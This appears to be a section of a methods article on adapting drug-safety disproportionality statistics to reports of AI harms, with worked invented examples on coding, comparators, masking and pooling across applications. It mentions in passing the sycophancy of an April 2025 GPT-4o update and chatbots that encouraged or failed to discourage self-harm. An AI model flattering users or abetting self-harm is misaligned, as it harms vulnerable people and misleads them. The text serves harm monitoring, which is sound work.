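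Reports of AI harms are harder to code consistently than medical events are with MedDRA. Doctors largely agree on what a stroke is, but two careful coders may well disagree about whether a chatbot's reply was sycophantic or merely kind.

### Several capabilities, and faults outside the model

Some reports involve more than one capability. If the hospital translates its summaries for patients who read Spanish, and a patient reports that a drug is missing, the model may have lost it while summarising or while translating. The English draft will usually show which. If the draft isn't available, the coder can enter both capabilities and mark each as "potential". Goals, Methods and Failures, the taxonomy of causes mentioned above, pairs each label with "known" or "potential" in this way, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The analyst can run each test twice, once with the known labels and once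 with all of them, and be more cautious about a pattern that appears only in the second run.

A report coded with two capabilities can count in a test of either one, but adding the capability groups together would count it twice. MedDRA avoids this by using only a term's primary category in totals across its top level. Influenza, for example, belongs to both infections and respiratory disorders, but its primary category is infections, so those totals count it only there.

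The fault may also lie in the software around the model. The hospital's system might never have passed the drug chart to the model, or might have cut a long record to fit the model's input limit. Kellogg and colleagues advise developers to confirm that a failure comes from the language model itself, since faults in the surrounding system may not generalise. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 incidents from running AI services into four causes: infrastructure, the model's configuration, the engine that runs the model, and operations. None of these is a weakness in what the model can do. The categories cover only the service, so the study can't show how often a wrong answer comes from the surrounding software, but a coder can use them as a list of other causes to check.

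The person reporting an error can seldom tell whether the model or something outside it was the cause. The capability code should therefore record the job the model was doing when the error appeared, and coders should add "cause outside the model" only when a log shows it. Even the errors at the invented hospital with three summarising jobs would be hard to classify by cause, because they came from the model's difficulty with long inputs but were fixed by changing the software. Omissions that cluster in one product on the application axis are an early hint of a fault in that product.

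Better logs would remove some of the guesswork. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes MedLog, a standard record of each use of an AI model in medicine. Kellogg and colleagues want each entry to include the capability involved. A coder who could look up the discharge summary in the log would not have to infer the capability from the pharmacist's letter.

### Fixing what counts as a case

Counting coded reports also requires a rule for which reports qualify. Mengesha and colleagues propose a question format called SORT, which specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" It adapts a format that doctors use to frame research questions.

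For the omitted drug, the question could be how many patients per quarter left hospital with a signed discharge summary that an AI tool had drafted and that lacked a current medicine. The woman with the blood thinner counts, and would count even if she hadn't had a stroke, but a patient whose doctor corrected the draft before signing it doesn't. Counting drafts instead of signed summaries would include that patient, and would measure the model alone instead of the model and the doctors together. Either question is reasonable, but an analyst who switches between them halfway through the year will see the count change even if the model and the doctors haven't.

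The self-harm search described earlier found twelve entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database. It used a SORT question that counted conversations in which an American user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the system encouraged or failed to discourage them. One person could therefore account for dozens of cases, and a suicide after a conversation in which the chatbot had responded well would not count as a case.

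Very specific questions get few full matches. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of suicides among teenagers with a language model's help, for which many reports would match only partially, such as those about adults or attempted suicides. They treat a high proportion of partial matches as a sign that the question is too narrow. Anyone who widens it should do so without looking at which models the partial matches concern, because otherwise they could easily pick the definition that makes one model look worst.

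Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many. SORT can also settle this, because the number of cases depends on the subject. In the earlier example of forty applications with a shared fault, there are 200 cases a month if the subject is a person affected by a summary and 40 if it is an application. Pooling usually needs cases counted by person affected.

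### Duplicates and composite stories

Several people may report the same event. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI Incident Database held 5,300 reports about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, or more than four reports per incident. The subset on self-driving vehicles had 565 reports about 75 incidents, or about seven and a half each. A count of reports therefore partly measures how much an incident interests journalists. A scheme that takes reports directly has the same problem on a smaller scale, for example when a patient, her daughter and her pharmacist all report the same event.

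The usual remedy is to give each incident a number, attach every report about it to that number, and count incidents instead of reports. The extra reports are worth keeping, because the daughter may have the transcript that the pharmacist lacked. Finding the matches is harder. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the World Health Organization's database of drug reports, uses a program called vigiMatch that scores pairs of reports by how many details agree, giving more weight to rare details. In AI reports, the same odd sentence quoted from a reply would be strong evidence of a duplicate, but a shared mention of ChatGPT would add almost nothing. The date of the incident is a better guide than the date of the report, since the self-driving incidents reached the database 170 days late on average.

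Matching reports too readily would merge separate events and hide the pattern that pooling is meant to find. For example, if the summaries of two patients at different hospitals omit a blood thinner in the same week, the two reports will be nearly identical. A program that matches on the error and the week will merge them. The program should match on details of the person and the event, such as age, place and what happened afterwards.

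Composite stories, meaning articles or statements about many cases at once, need separate treatment. A professional body's warning about chatbots is one example. Mengesha and colleagues also put their self-harm question to the OECD's monitor, and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, the latter involving four people. Their procedure for incident databases is not to name a trend when either period has fewer than three matches, so they had to estimate the trend from other data.

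Composite stories are still worth keeping. A coder can tag them, leave them out of every count, and use them as leads. For example, if a newspaper mentions six families, someone can try to find the six cases.

### How well language models code

Reading thousands of reports by hand is slow, so schemes will use language models for much of the coding. Researchers usually measure how well two coders agree with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If $p_o$ is the share of reports on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

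$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters when the harm is rare. Two coders who each mark 10% of reports as self-harm at random will agree on 82% of them. If coders with the same 10% rate agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.5.

Mengesha and colleagues compared one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with human assessors on two SORT questions. Three people assessed incidents for the question about injuries by self-driving vehicles, and four did so for the question about chatbots. The table shows average kappas.

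| Question | Decision | Model with humans | Humans with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles | Right subject | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Self-driving vehicles | Right risk event | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Self-driving vehicles | Both | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Chatbots | Right subject | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Chatbots | Right risk event | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Chatbots | Both | 0.81 | 0.68 |

The model agreed with the humans on the combined decision at least as well as they agreed with one another. But it was much worse at recognising the risk event in the vehicle cases, which the combined figure doesn't show. The check was also very small, with three or four model-human pairings per question and only one run of the model. One pairing agreed perfectly, possibly because the human had seen the model's labels. Mengesha and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check and say that a stronger one would need a second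 model, a second run and at least five assessors. Newer models may well do better, but each needs its own check.

High agreement between a model and human coders may not carry over to new reports. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a language model identified which of 171 work tasks AI had affected in each of 286 incidents. On 100 incidents, its kappa against two researchers' agreed answers was 0.76. The researchers then refined the prompt, ran it again on the same 100 incidents, and got 0.97. The second figure is probably too high, since a prompt adjusted to those incidents will tend to do better on them than on new ones.

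The largest check comes from software security. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 risk categories, plus a label for incidents that fitted none. A human reviewer labelled 1,200 incidents, each before seeing the models' votes. Precision, the share of incidents placed in a category that belong there, ranged from 13% to 93%. The low scores came mostly where categories overlap. For example, exposing a system's hidden instructions and overriding them are separate categories, but attackers often expose the instructions in order to override them. Precision for the exposure category was 31%.

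All their hand checks of precision used entries from security databases, which read like engineering notes. None used the 342 incidents drawn from news summaries of harm, which are much closer to what a patient or a relative would write. A scheme should therefore test its coder on a random sample of its own reports, have people label the sample before seeing the machine's answers, and publish the results by category. It is also sensible to run several models and have a person review their disagreements, though this will miss errors shared by all the models.

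### What miscoding does to a ratio

The statistics of drug safety compare a harm's share of the reports about one model with its share of the reports about others. Suppose the true shares are 4% and 1%, so the ratio is 4. The coder makes the same errors whichever model a report concerns. It finds 80% of the real cases, a figure known as its recall, and wrongly applies the label to 2% of the other reports. The coded share for the first model is then

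$$0.80 \times 4\% + 0.02 \times 96\% = 5.12\%$$

and for the others it is

$$0.80 \times 1\% + 0.02 \times 99\% = 2.78\%$$

The ratio has fallen from 4 to about 1.8, although the coder labels more than 97% of the reports correctly. It fell because false alarms add nearly the same amount to both shares. Without them, the coder would find shares of 3.2% and 0.8%, and the ratio would still be 4, although there would be fewer cases to count. So when a harm is rare, a coder that misses some cases usually distorts the ratio less than one that labels too freely.

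Errors about the model have a similar effect. If 30% of the reports filed under the first model really concern its rivals, its measured share is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 1% = 3.1%, and the ratio falls from 4 to 3.1 even if the coder labels every harm correctly. This is another reason to look up the model from the product and the date instead of asking the public to name it.

Random errors therefore pull a ratio towards 1 on average, though in a small pool chance can push it either way. An analyst who has measured the coder's errors can correct for them by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the coded share and dividing the result by the recall minus the false-alarm rate. For the first model, that is 3.12% divided by 0.78, which returns the true 4%. But a small mistake in the measured rates can distort the correction. If the analyst believes the false-alarm rate is 2.5% when it is really 2%, the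 corrected ratio comes out above 9. Lambros and Wilson account for this uncertainty with a statistical model, and some of their categories could then fall anywhere across ten or more places in the ranking. Having a person read every report that the machine has labelled with a rare harm is generally safer, because it reduces false alarms at the start.

Some miscoding is systematic. After the headlines of April 2025, a coder who saw "GPT-4o" on a report would probably have been more willing to code the reply as sycophantic. This bias pushes the ratio away from 1 and can create a false signal, and collecting more reports won't correct it. Hiding the model's name until the harm and capability codes are final prevents most of this bias and takes little effort.

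## Testing whether a harm is over-represented in a model's reports

Once the reports are coded, an analyst can compare a harm's share of the reports about one model with its share of the reports about other models. If the first share is larger, the harm is over-represented. Drug safety researchers call this *disproportionality*, and the set of other reports is the *comparator*.

### The two-by-two table

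The calculation uses four counts, shown below with invented numbers for a model M and a harm H. H could be any code from the lists, such as omissions from summaries.

| | Harm H | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 24 (*a*) | 776 (*b*) | 800 |
| All other models | 60 (*c*) | 5,940 (*d*) | 6,000 |
| Total | 84 | 6,716 | 6,800 |

The analyst removes duplicates first, and leaves out incidents whose model nobody could identify. The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides H's share of M's reports by its share of the comparator's:

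$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{24/800}{60/6{,}000} = 3.0$$

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) makes the same comparison with odds, meaning reports of H divided by reports of everything else:

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{24 \times 5{,}940}{776 \times 60} = 3.06$$

The PRR and ROR are nearly equal because H is a small share of the reports. If H made up 30% of M's reports and 10% of the others', the PRR would still be 3 but the ROR would be 3.9.

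Some of M's 24 reports may be luck. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of ratios that fit the counts reasonably well when chance is the only source of error:

$$\exp\left(\ln \text{ROR} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{a}+\tfrac{1}{b}+\tfrac{1}{c}+\tfrac{1}{d}}\right)$$

Here the interval runs from 1.90 to 4.94. The smallest count contributes most to the width, so collecting more reports about other harms would barely narrow it. The interval also doesn't account for miscoding or any other systematic error.

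The usual rule flags H for investigation if M has at least three reports of it and the lower limit of the interval is above 1. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists this rule and its common variants. One variant requires a PRR of at least 2, three reports, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts depart from equal shares, and in this table it is about 21.5. Some analysts require five reports, a threshold that *Safety Profiles Related to Dosing Errors of Rapid-Acting Insulin Analogs* attributes to European Medicines Agency guidelines. M's reports of H meet all of these criteria.

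A scheme that tests every pair of model and harm will flag some pairs by chance. Suling and Pigeot (2012), in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, note that 15,000 drugs and 15,000 reactions make 225 million tables. An AI scheme with 20 models and 50 harm codes has only 1,000, but even if no model differed from the rest, the lower limit would exceed 1 by chance in up to about 25 of them. The three-report minimum removes some of these. Awadallah, Irfan and colleagues (2026), in *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, tested 79 reactions to a pair of blood-cancer drugs without correction, and accepted that about four results could look unusual by chance.

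*A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) describes stricter tests, called likelihood ratio tests, which take one drug at a time and find the reaction that stands out most. The analyst then simulates many databases in which that drug has no over-represented reaction, and flags the reaction in the real data only if it stands out more than the top reaction in nearly all the simulated ones. Free software does this, and a table of 20 models by 50 harms is tiny by drug-safety standards. But monitoring staff who have time to read 25 extra sets of reports may reasonably prefer the simple rule, since a false flag takes an afternoon to rule out and a missed fault keeps causing harm.

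### Shrinkage for small counts

Most pairs of model and harm in a young scheme will have only a few reports, and simple ratios behave badly there. Shrinkage methods start from the *expected count*, the number of reports of H that M would have if H's share were the same for every model:

$$E = \frac{(a+b)(a+c)}{a+b+c+d} = \frac{800 \times 84}{6{,}800} = 9.9$$

M has 24 reports of H, about 2.4 times the expected count. This ratio is lower than the PRR because the 84 reports of H include M's own. If a small model's expected count for a rare harm is 0.1, one person's report gives a ratio of 10. Shrinkage moves such ratios towards 1, and moves them further when there are fewer reports.

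The *information component* (IC) does this by adding half a report to both numbers and taking the logarithm to base 2:

$$\text{IC} = \log_2\frac{a+0.5}{E+0.5} = \log_2\frac{24.5}{10.4} = 1.24$$

An IC of 0 means that M has as many reports as expected, and each further unit means a doubling. Some descriptions of the IC leave out the halves, and that version shrinks nothing. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of a class of diabetes drugs, gives an approximation for the lower limit of the IC:

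$$\text{IC} - \frac{3.3}{\sqrt{a+0.5}} - \frac{2}{(a+0.5)^{1.5}}$$

For M this is 0.56, which is above the usual threshold of 0, so the IC also flags H. The next table applies the formulas to three invented cases, each with a plain ratio of 10.

| Reports | Expected | Plain ratio | Ratio after shrinkage | Lower limit of the IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.5 | −2.46 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 10 | 4.4 | 0.06 |
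| 30 | 3 | 10 | 8.7 | 2.51 |

One report falls far short, three barely pass, and thirty keep most of their ratio.

The methods can disagree about a harm that nobody has reported for any other model. Suppose a model has three reports of a new harm and 197 reports of other harms, while its rivals have no reports of the new harm and 1,000 of others. Calculating the ROR would then mean dividing by zero, so analysts commonly add 0.5 to all four counts, as *Early postmarketing reporting patterns of resmetirom in FAERS* does. This gives an ROR of 35, with an interval from 1.8 to 689, which flags the harm. The IC's lower limit is −0.26, which does not flag it. Because the methods disagree, someone should read the three reports.

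The *empirical Bayes geometric mean* (EBGM) uses the data to estimate how much to shrink each ratio. It assumes that the true ratios of observed to expected reports, across all pairs of product and harm, follow a common distribution. The standard version uses a mixture of two curves, so that most ratios can be near 1 while a minority are much higher. The software fits this distribution to all the pairs in the database, then combines it with the count for one pair to get a distribution of plausible ratios for that pair. The EBGM is the geometric mean of that second distribution. It is close to the plain ratio for a pair with hundreds of reports, and close to what is typical for the database for a pair with one report. According to Cutroneo and colleagues, the usual threshold is that EB05, the lower end of a 90% interval, must be at least 2.

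The four counts above are not enough to calculate an EBGM for M, because it also depends on the counts for all the other models and harms. Drug databases have millions of drug-event pairs from which to estimate the prior distribution, but a scheme with 1,000 model-harm pairs, most of them with no reports, would estimate it poorly.

Both shrinkage methods also assume that each product supplies a negligible fraction of the database, as Van Holle and Bauchau (2014) note in *The upper bound to the Relative Reporting Ratio*. This is roughly true of drugs, but one company's model could easily supply most of the reports in an AI scheme. A model can't have more reports of H than the database contains, so its ratio of observed to expected reports can't exceed the total number of reports divided by the number about that model. A model with 60% of all reports therefore can't score above 1.7, even if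 every report of H concerns it, so it can't reach the EB05 threshold of 2. The PRR and ROR have no such ceiling, because they leave the model's own reports out of the comparator.

A new scheme should probably start with the ROR and the IC, which anybody can check in a spreadsheet. Some drug studies run four methods on the same reports, so agreement between the methods shows only that the result doesn't depend on the choice of formula. These studies still treat agreement as strong evidence. For example, *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* labels a signal "high-confidence" if it passes all four.

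### Why unknown exposure can drop out

Mengesha and colleagues observe that a raw count of AI incidents depends on how much people use a system, how often it harms them, and how readily anyone reports the harm. Writing each count as the product of these three factors shows why the ratio can be useful when usage is unknown.

Let $n$ be the exposure, $h$ the harm rate and $r$ the reporting rate. The subscripts are M for the model, C for the comparator, H for the harm of interest and O for other harms:

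$$a = n_M h_{MH} r_{MH} \qquad b = n_M h_{MO} r_{MO}$$

$$c = n_C h_{CH} r_{CH} \qquad d = n_C h_{CO} r_{CO}$$

In the ROR, which is $ad/bc$, both exposures appear above and below the line and cancel:

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{h_{MH}/h_{CH}}{h_{MO}/h_{CO}} \times \frac{r_{MH}\,r_{CO}}{r_{MO}\,r_{CH}}$$

The analyst therefore doesn't need to know whether M handled a million conversations or a billion. The second fraction, which contains the reporting rates, also cancels if reporting differs by model or by harm but not by the combination of the two. Suppose M's users are twice as likely as other people to report anything, and everybody is five times as likely to report H as other harms. M's users report H at ten times the basic rate, so the fraction is (10 × 1)/(2 × 5) = 1. In the PRR, exposure and the difference between models also cancel, but the difference between harms cancels only approximately,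 and only when H is rare.

The condition fails when a particular combination of model and harm has its own reporting rate, which may happen after newspapers link the two. If M's users become three times as likely to report H but no more likely to report other harms, the ROR triples even though no more people are hurt. In *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025) list media attention and drug-label warnings among the factors that affect reporting of a particular reaction to a particular drug.

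Exposure cancels only if H and the other harms arise from the same exposure. Omissions from summaries can happen only when a model summarises, while the other harms can happen in any task. If summaries are 30% of M's work and 10% of its rivals', the ROR for omissions will be 3 even when all the models summarise equally well, so a difference in how people use the models can look like a fault in M.

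When both conditions hold, the ROR is M's relative rate of H divided by its relative rate of all other harms, so it doesn't change if an update increases every harm by the same factor. Suppose a model has 8 reports of H and 792 others, which makes its ROR against the same comparator 1. If an update doubles every harm the model causes, the counts become 16 and 1,584 and the ROR is still 1, even though twice as many people are being hurt. Collecting more data would not change the ratio. An update can also raise the ratio by improving the model. If M's developer halved every harm except H, the 776 other reports would fall to 388 and the ROR would rise from 3.1 to 6.1.

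A ratio near 1 therefore does not show that a model is safe. Cutroneo and colleagues make the same point about drugs, and also advise against using the ratios to compare the safety of different drugs. If H has an ROR of 4 for one model and 2 for another, the first model may still be safer, because it may cause very few other harms. To notice that a model has become more harmful in every way, a monitor has to track the number of reports over time and compare it with an estimate of how much the model is used.

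### Choosing the comparator

Drug databases contain only people who took a drug, and an AI scheme receives reports only from people who used a model. In both cases the analyst has to choose which other reports to use as the baseline.

The default comparator is reports about all other models. It is the largest set, but it can't reveal a fault that all the models share. For example, flattery won't stand out in one chatbot's reports if every chatbot flatters its users. In a medical example from Cutroneo and colleagues, a cancer drug that damages the heart may have a clear signal when compared with the whole database but lose it when compared with other cancer drugs, because many of those damage the heart too.

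However, the comparison group sometimes needs to be narrower, because different products reach different people. Fusaroli and colleagues found 167 reports of stroke with insulin in the World Health Organization's database, where they expected 114. Insulin users have diabetes, which raises the risk of stroke. Among reports listing diabetes as the reason for treatment, there were 81 strokes against 166 expected, so the signal disappeared. People who use companion chatbots may similarly be lonelier or more distressed than those who use a spreadsheet assistant. If a model used mainly for companionship has a high ratio for self-harm, an analyst should compare it with companion products built on other models before treating the ratio as a fault in the model.

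Narrowing the comparison to a subgroup can also uncover a harm. The antibiotic ceftriaxone had fewer reports of hepatitis than expected overall (297 against 350), but more than expected among patients aged 75 to 86 (58 against 34) and among patients older than that (31 against 13). A fault in an AI model that appears only in very long conversations, or only in one language, could be missed in the same way. Hammad, Naylor and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, are wary of subgroup results because every subgroup adds more tests and smaller counts. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend starting with the full database and then running narrower comparisons chosen in advance, which seems a sensible order for AI as well.

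After an update, the previous version of the same model is often the best comparator, since the applications and many of the users stay the same. It usually has far fewer reports, though. If the old version had 6 reports of H and 594 others, the ROR for M is again 3.06, but the interval widens to between 1.24 and 7.54. Anything else that changed between the two periods can also affect the comparison, and reports about the old version have had longer to arrive. Checking whether H's share of reports rose for rival models over the same weeks helps to rule out a general change. This comparator detects only an increase from the old version to the new one. For example, comparing the April 2025 update to GPT-4o with the late-March version would have treated the late-March version as normal, although by Altman's account it was already too sycophantic.

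The analyst also chooses which other harms go in the second column. Restricting them to errors in the same capability makes the assumption of shared exposure more plausible. For omissions from summaries, the second column would contain other summarising errors, which also need a summary to occur. But a model whose summaries are poor in every respect will then look normal.

A surge of reports about one well-publicized harm can also inflate this column. Suppose 1,600 people report M for flattery in the month after a news story. M then has 24 reports of H among 2,400, which is 1%, and the PRR falls from 3 to 1. Removing reports of flattery from both rows restores it. Awadallah and colleagues did a similar check by dropping every report that mentioned an infection, to see whether the infections were masking other reactions.

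### Masking

A single product in the comparator can also hide a signal, an effect known in drug safety as masking. In the invented table, suppose one companion app built on another model supplies 1,000 of the comparator's 6,000 reports and 50 of its 60 cases of H. Without that app, the comparator has 10 cases in 5,000 reports, or 0.2%. M's share is still 3%, so its PRR rises from 3 to 15.

M was already flagged in this example, so masking only made the signal look weaker. A model with 8 cases in 800 reports would have had a PRR of 1 and would not have been flagged. With the app removed, that model's PRR is 5 and the lower limit of its ROR is about 2. The app also deserves attention, because 5% of its reports concern H.

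Fusaroli and colleagues describe a case in which this delayed a signal by seven years. Statins, the cholesterol drugs, are a known cause of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, and account for 43% of the reports of it in the WHO database. With those reports included, rhabdomyolysis was not visibly over-represented in reports for the antidepressant venlafaxine until 2010. With them removed, the signal was visible in 2003, when there were 14 reports and 6 expected.

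Reports about AI are likely to be lopsided in the same way. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* linked 943 adverse event reports to 823 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Most of the reports concerned two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, so comparing another device with "all other AI devices" would mainly mean comparing it with those two.

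A simple safeguard is to repeat each test without the product that contributes the most cases of the harm, and publish both results. This rule needs to be set in advance, or an analyst could keep removing products until the model under study looked bad. Adding irrelevant reports to the comparator inflates M's PRR. If the scheme imported 6,000 reports about an image generator, none of them involving H, H's share of the comparator's reports would halve to 0.5% and M's PRR would double to 6.

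### How the ratios compare with measured risks

People often misread a PRR of 3 as meaning that the product triples the risk. For some drugs, researchers can compare the PRR with the relative risk from formal studies, which is the rate of a harm among people who take the drug divided by the rate among people who don't. Cutroneo and colleagues review these comparisons and describe the correlations as moderate to weak. The correlations hold only for objective reactions that result from how the drug works and not from the patient's illness.

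Across fifteen drug reactions on which European regulators acted between 2007 and 2010, the relative risk rose with the PRR but much more slowly. A line fitted to the fifteen gives a relative risk of about 2 at a PRR of 3, and about 4.3 at a PRR of 15. The PRRs were calculated using only reports from before doctors recognised the reactions. Because all fifteen were well-established reactions, the comparison cannot show how often a high PRR is a false alarm.

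An over-represented harm can be a false alarm. Hammad and colleagues describe an early analysis that found disproportionately many reports of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, among people taking statins. A Food and Drug Administration investigation and later epidemiological studies found no increased risk.

*Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* shows that a harm's share of a drug's reports is an upper limit on its risk per exposure if there are no more harmful episodes than exposures and people report this harm at least as readily as the drug's other harms. For H and M the limit would be 24 in 800, or 3%. That might be informative about a risky drug, but it is nearly useless for a fault as rare as the lost negation, which occurs once in 20,000 summaries in the earlier example.

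Cutroneo and colleagues accept the ratios as a rough guide to importance only for deciding what to look at first, when no trial or epidemiological study exists and the analyst has dealt with the likely biases. AI models will often lack such studies. An ROR of 8 with serious injuries is a good reason to investigate one harm before another with an ROR of 2, but neither number should be publicized as a measure of danger.

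### No published use on AI reports

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a PRR, an ROR or a shrinkage estimate calculated from reports about AI models. Sidhu and colleagues describe the analysis of AI incidents as "nascent" and find that most of it identifies causes or draws general lessons. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) is perhaps the closest proposal, with a framework for finding systemic harms in individual reports. Missing data probably explain much of the gap, since a two-by-two table needs the model's name on every report and the public databases often lack it.

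The thresholds in this section are borrowed from drug safety, and nobody knows how many false flags they would produce for AI. There is little reason to expect them to work as well for AI, since their performance varies even within drug safety. Hammad and colleagues cite a comparison of several methods across databases run by national agencies, international bodies and companies. No method was best in every database, and the results depended heavily on the database and the threshold.

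A scheme can check its thresholds against cases with known answers. Awadallah and colleagues used reactions already on the two drugs' labels, which the method should find, and complaints such as headache and nausea, for which they expected no unusual result from the combination. An AI scheme could use GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025 as a known fault, if it holds reports from that month, and slow replies as a complaint for which it expects no unusual result. If M's ratio for slow replies is also 3, the cause may be who is reporting.

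Anyone who publishes such results can adapt READUS-PV, a guideline with a checklist for reporting disproportionality analyses. Experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on it through a modified Delphi process, a structured way of reaching consensus. Hammad and colleagues summarise a survey of 100 published analyses that showed the need for such a guideline. Of these analyses, 78% didn't clearly define the cases, the reactions or the comparators, and 32% didn't state a threshold. For an AI scheme, the equivalent details would include the model versions and their dates, the edition of the code list, the rule for duplicates, the comparator and the number of pairs tested.

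Hammad and colleagues, who all work for the drug company Takeda, doubt that a checklist is enough. It hasn't yet been shown to reduce false alarms, and clear reporting doesn't remove bias from the underlying data. They want regulators, companies and academics to agree on which unverified signals anyone should publish. They are right to worry about needless alarm, since patients have stopped useful drugs over weaker evidence than an ROR of 3. But a drug regulator can order further study of a signal it keeps private. An outside body monitoring AI models usually can't order such a study, and publishing the ratio with its counts and caveats may be its only way to get a developer to look into the signal.

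## Pooling across applications that share a capability

These ratios need a reasonable number of reports, and a single application often has only a few. In the hospital that Kellogg and colleagues imagine, staff trace omissions to long inputs only after grouping the flags from three summarising jobs. In another of their imagined cases, a rare word fragment, repeated many times in one patient's notes, makes the model write biased language. Simulations confirm that the other summarising jobs share the weakness, so the hospital adds one input filter for all of them.

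In both cases the jobs share a fault. An analyst doesn't know that in advance, and pooling reports can make jobs appear to share a fault when they don't.

### What pooling adds

In the first of three invented examples, four applications use the same model to summarise documents. Each has 100 reports, 4 of which concern omissions. For each application, the analyst also has 400 reports about similar products built on other models, 8 of which concern omissions.

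The ROR for each application is 2.04, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 6.92. The usual rule requires a lower limit above 1, so it flags none of them. Together, the four applications have 16 omissions in 400 reports, against 32 in 1,600 for the comparators. The ROR is still 2.04, but the interval now runs from 1.11 to 3.76, so the rule flags omissions. Having four times as many reports halves the standard error, which measures how much the logarithm of the ratio varies by chance. Pooling three applications would have barely met the threshold, with a lower limit of 1.01.

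This gain depends on having four separate comparators. If the analyst reuses one set of 400 comparator reports for every application, the correct pooled comparison is 16 in 400 against 8 in 400. The interval then runs from 0.86 to 4.83, and the rule flags nothing. It is easy to get this wrong in a spreadsheet, because adding up the four two-by-two tables counts the same 8 comparator reports four times and gives a lower limit of 1.11 again.

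### When one application causes the whole signal

In the second invented example, one application has 12 omissions in 100 reports and the other three have 2 in 100 each. The comparators are unchanged. The first application's ROR is 6.7 and the others' are exactly 1, but the pooled ROR is 2.3, with an interval from 1.28 to 4.16. An analyst who saw only the pooled figure would conclude that the model drops information in all four products.

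A heterogeneity test checks whether the separate ratios differ by more than chance would explain. A common one, Cochran's Q, gives each application a weight $w_i$, which is 1 divided by the squared standard error of its log ratio:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1/a_i + 1/b_i + 1/c_i + 1/d_i} \qquad Q = \sum_i w_i\,(\ln \text{ROR}_i - m)^2$$

Here $m$ is the weighted average of the log ratios. If all four applications have the same true ratio, Q should be about 3 (the number of applications minus one), and it will exceed 7.8 only about one time in twenty. In the second example Q is 8.3.

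| | Shared fault | One bad application |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per 100 reports | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 12, 2, 2, 2 |
| Separate RORs | 2.0 each | 6.7, 1, 1, 1 |
| Pooled ROR (95% interval) | 2.04 (1.11 to 3.76) | 2.31 (1.28 to 4.16) |
| Cochran's Q | 0 | 8.3 |
| Pooled ROR without the highest application | 2.04 (1.01 to 4.13) | 1.00 (0.41 to 2.47) |

The last row is a cruder check that needs no statistics. A shared fault should still be visible after the analyst removes the application with the highest ratio, but in the second example the apparent fault disappears.

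With small counts, the heterogeneity test often misses real differences. If the bad application had 8 omissions instead of 12, Q would be 4.4, and a value this high occurs by chance about one time in five. The pooled ROR would be 1.8 with a lower limit of 0.94, so the rule would not flag the pool. Testing the bad application separately would give an ROR of 4.3 with a lower limit of 1.56, which the rule would flag. A scheme should therefore run both pooled and separate tests.

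A large Q can occur even when the fault lies in the shared model rather than in one product's own software. Suppose the model drops information only when the input is very long, as in the imagined hospital. An application that summarises whole medical histories will then have a high ratio, and one that summarises short emails will have a ratio near 1. The next step is to regroup the reports by input length. If omissions are common among long inputs in every application, the fault is shared.

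### Sharing strength between applications

Testing each application separately ignores what the others show, and full pooling ignores the differences between them. A hierarchical model is a compromise. It assumes that the applications' true log ratios are spread around a common average $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$, and estimates both from the data. It then moves each application's ratio towards the average:

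$$\text{adjusted } \ln \text{ROR}_i = \frac{\tau^2 \ln \text{ROR}_i + v_i\,\mu}{\tau^2 + v_i}$$

The term $v_i$ is the squared standard error, which is larger when an application has few reports, so that application's ratio moves further towards the average of related applications. Shrinkage methods for small counts work the same way, except that they move the ratio towards 1.

In the one-bad-application example, a simple version of this calculation gives $\tau^2$ of about 0.85. The first application's ratio falls from 6.7 to 5.1, and the other three ratios rise from 1 to 1.3. The average ratio is 1.8, with an interval from 0.58 to 5.7, so the results no longer support a general fault, but the first application still stands out. In the shared-fault example, the estimated $\tau^2$ is zero, and every application gets the pooled ratio of 2.04.

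The method makes the three healthy applications look slightly worse than their own reports indicate, because it treats them as similar to a bad one. Four applications are also too few to estimate the spread between them well. The estimate of exactly zero in the shared-fault example is surely too confident, and a fuller analysis would account for this with wider intervals. The method makes more sense when there are dozens of applications and many have only two or three relevant reports.

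### Different uses of the same model

In the third invented example, two models are equally safe and each has 1,000 reports. For both models, 5% of reports from companion apps mention self-harm, compared with 0.5% of reports from other uses. But 80% of model A's reports come from companion apps, compared with 20% of model B's.

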